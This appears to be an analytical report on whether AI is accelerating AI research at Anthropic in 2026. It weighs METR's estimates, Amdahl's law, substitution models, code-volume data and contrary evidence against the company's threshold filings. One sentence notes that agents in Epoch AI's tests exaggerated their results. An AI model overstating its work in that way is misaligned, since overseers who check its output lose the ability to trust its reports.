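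METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
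| Index growth for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Index growth with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That could still meet the policy's condition on causes, which requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling.

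Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore hide both support for the conclusion and some reasons to doubt it.

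This assessment included the same early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested in September. METR thought this model probably could not do all of Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both can be true because a company can work much faster while people still do an essential part of the job.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is

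1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 20 |

If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would go at most five times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other 20%. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also uses a factor of five. An agent that could never choose a research question could therefore speed up research dramatically, if choosing questions took only a small part of researchers' time.

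Raising the share of work done instantly from 80% to 95% increases the maximum speed-up from fivefold to 20-fold, and full automation would remove the limit set by the work people still do. A model that speeds up most of the work but can't do all of it is still much less dangerous than one that can.

The time people spend checking an agent's work limits s. Suppose the agent does its 80% instantly, but people need a quarter of the time that work originally took to check the results. Then s is 4, and the overall speed-up falls from five to 2.5. Agents that exaggerate their results, as several did in Epoch AI's tests, make this checking harder to skip.

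### Researchers who shift their effort

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But if code becomes cheap, they might run ten experiments instead of spending a week working out which one would be most useful. Kwa (2026) modelled this for METR, though other METR staff disagree with some of the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa treats research as a combination of coding and other work, with a parameter σ (the elasticity of substitution) that measures how easily one can replace the other. If coding originally took a share β of researchers' time and AI makes it g times faster, the researcher's speed-up is

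U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is g^β. The table applies the model to a researcher who originally spent half their time coding.

| How easily code can replace other work (σ) | Speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Speed-up if coding is instant |
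|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.50 | No limit |

Shifting effort can therefore weaken a bottleneck or remove it entirely. The answer depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

Kwa avoided this problem by using the amount of code researchers produced instead of how much faster they wrote it. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If σ were 0, rational researchers would never have more than doubled their code, because extra code would be useless without more of everything else.

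If σ is 0.5, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding became about 23 times faster and fell to 17% of researchers' time. If σ is 2, it implies that coding became only 4.8 times faster and rose to 83% of their time. The overall speed-up is almost the same in both cases, at 2.75 and 2.91 times respectively.

Code volume is a weak measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may ask for code that they would not have written themselves. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's central estimate falls from about 2.5 to between 1.84 and 2.08.

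More recent figures make the method less reliable. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In Kwa's model, that gives a speed-up of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2. The lower figure would require coding to be about 550 times faster per hour, which is hard to believe. Much of the new code is probably worth little.

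### How much faster researchers would have to be

Research progress depends on computing power as well as people, so doubling researchers' speed less than doubles the pace of research. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. The 2.83-fold researcher speed-up in Kwa's simplest model would multiply the pace by 1.77.

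Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a higher figure. AI capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and better methods, so to double the pace of overall progress, AI would have to make methods improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests that the required increase in researchers' speed may currently be about tenfold, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

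With a fixed mix of work, AI would have to reduce the time needed for at least 75% of researchers' work to almost nothing to produce a fourfold speed-up, and for at least 90% to produce a tenfold one. In a March 2026 survey that Kwa cites, the median Anthropic employee estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about a twelvefold increase from Anthropic's internal models.

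Such reports are weak evidence. In an early-2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Programmers with more experience of AI may judge better, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely. The gap between METR's estimate of overall progress and these doubts about labour is a good reason to treat the doubling as uncertain. Cotra's calculation could also be wrong, because it relies on simple assumptions about how labour and computing power combine.

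### Claude's share of the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models judge how much of the work Claude had led, so it could be too high or too low.

If the 26% took people no time and everything else stayed the same, research labour would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also speeds up work that people lead. People would have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast to double their overall speed, and about three times as fast to quadruple it. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with a large acceleration but does not show that one occurred.

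The rise over six months is more striking than the level, because any constant bias in the ratings would affect both months. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the rest of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which is doubtful if agents keep struggling with research judgement.

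Other Anthropic figures cover narrower abilities. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The figure is unaudited, and Anthropic published it within days of filing to go public. Even if it is accurate, the success rate does not measure how much time the remaining failures took up.

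### Evidence against a doubling

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

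About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is weaker evidence than the steady index, because someone who spends five minutes steering an agent may still save a day of work.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (described in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Even so, the October result may already be out of date. It also concerns a different company, so it is not direct evidence about Anthropic.

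The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, but agents have done much worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. Including other developers' models cuts the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The first would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, while the second could make 1.9 the better estimate.

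An index can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models had arrived. METR's 80% estimate is meant to separate AI's contribution from causes like this, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate.

### Disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed it

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup factor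 of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it does not mean a catastrophe is likely.

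On November 2, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

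Based on observed progress alone, the evidence is close to even on whether the threshold has been met. The central estimate of index growth is slightly below two, and the interval extends well to either side. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, which may not be the average that METR used. The case that the threshold has been met is stronger if expected progress also counts, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But such forecasts can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

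Waiting for proof would also take time. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and individual models score about four points above or below the trend. If the pace doubled, the index would be less than four points higher than expected after three months, which could easily be chance. After six months the difference would be seven or eight points and much clearer, but the company would already have made a normal year's progress. In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

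At the threshold, the policy calls for Anthropic to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. It also calls for systematic alignment tests and further risk reports with outside review. These measures would make sense even if the true factor were 1.7, and they would burden Anthropic much less than stopping research. But outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic chose the right moment, because it does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.
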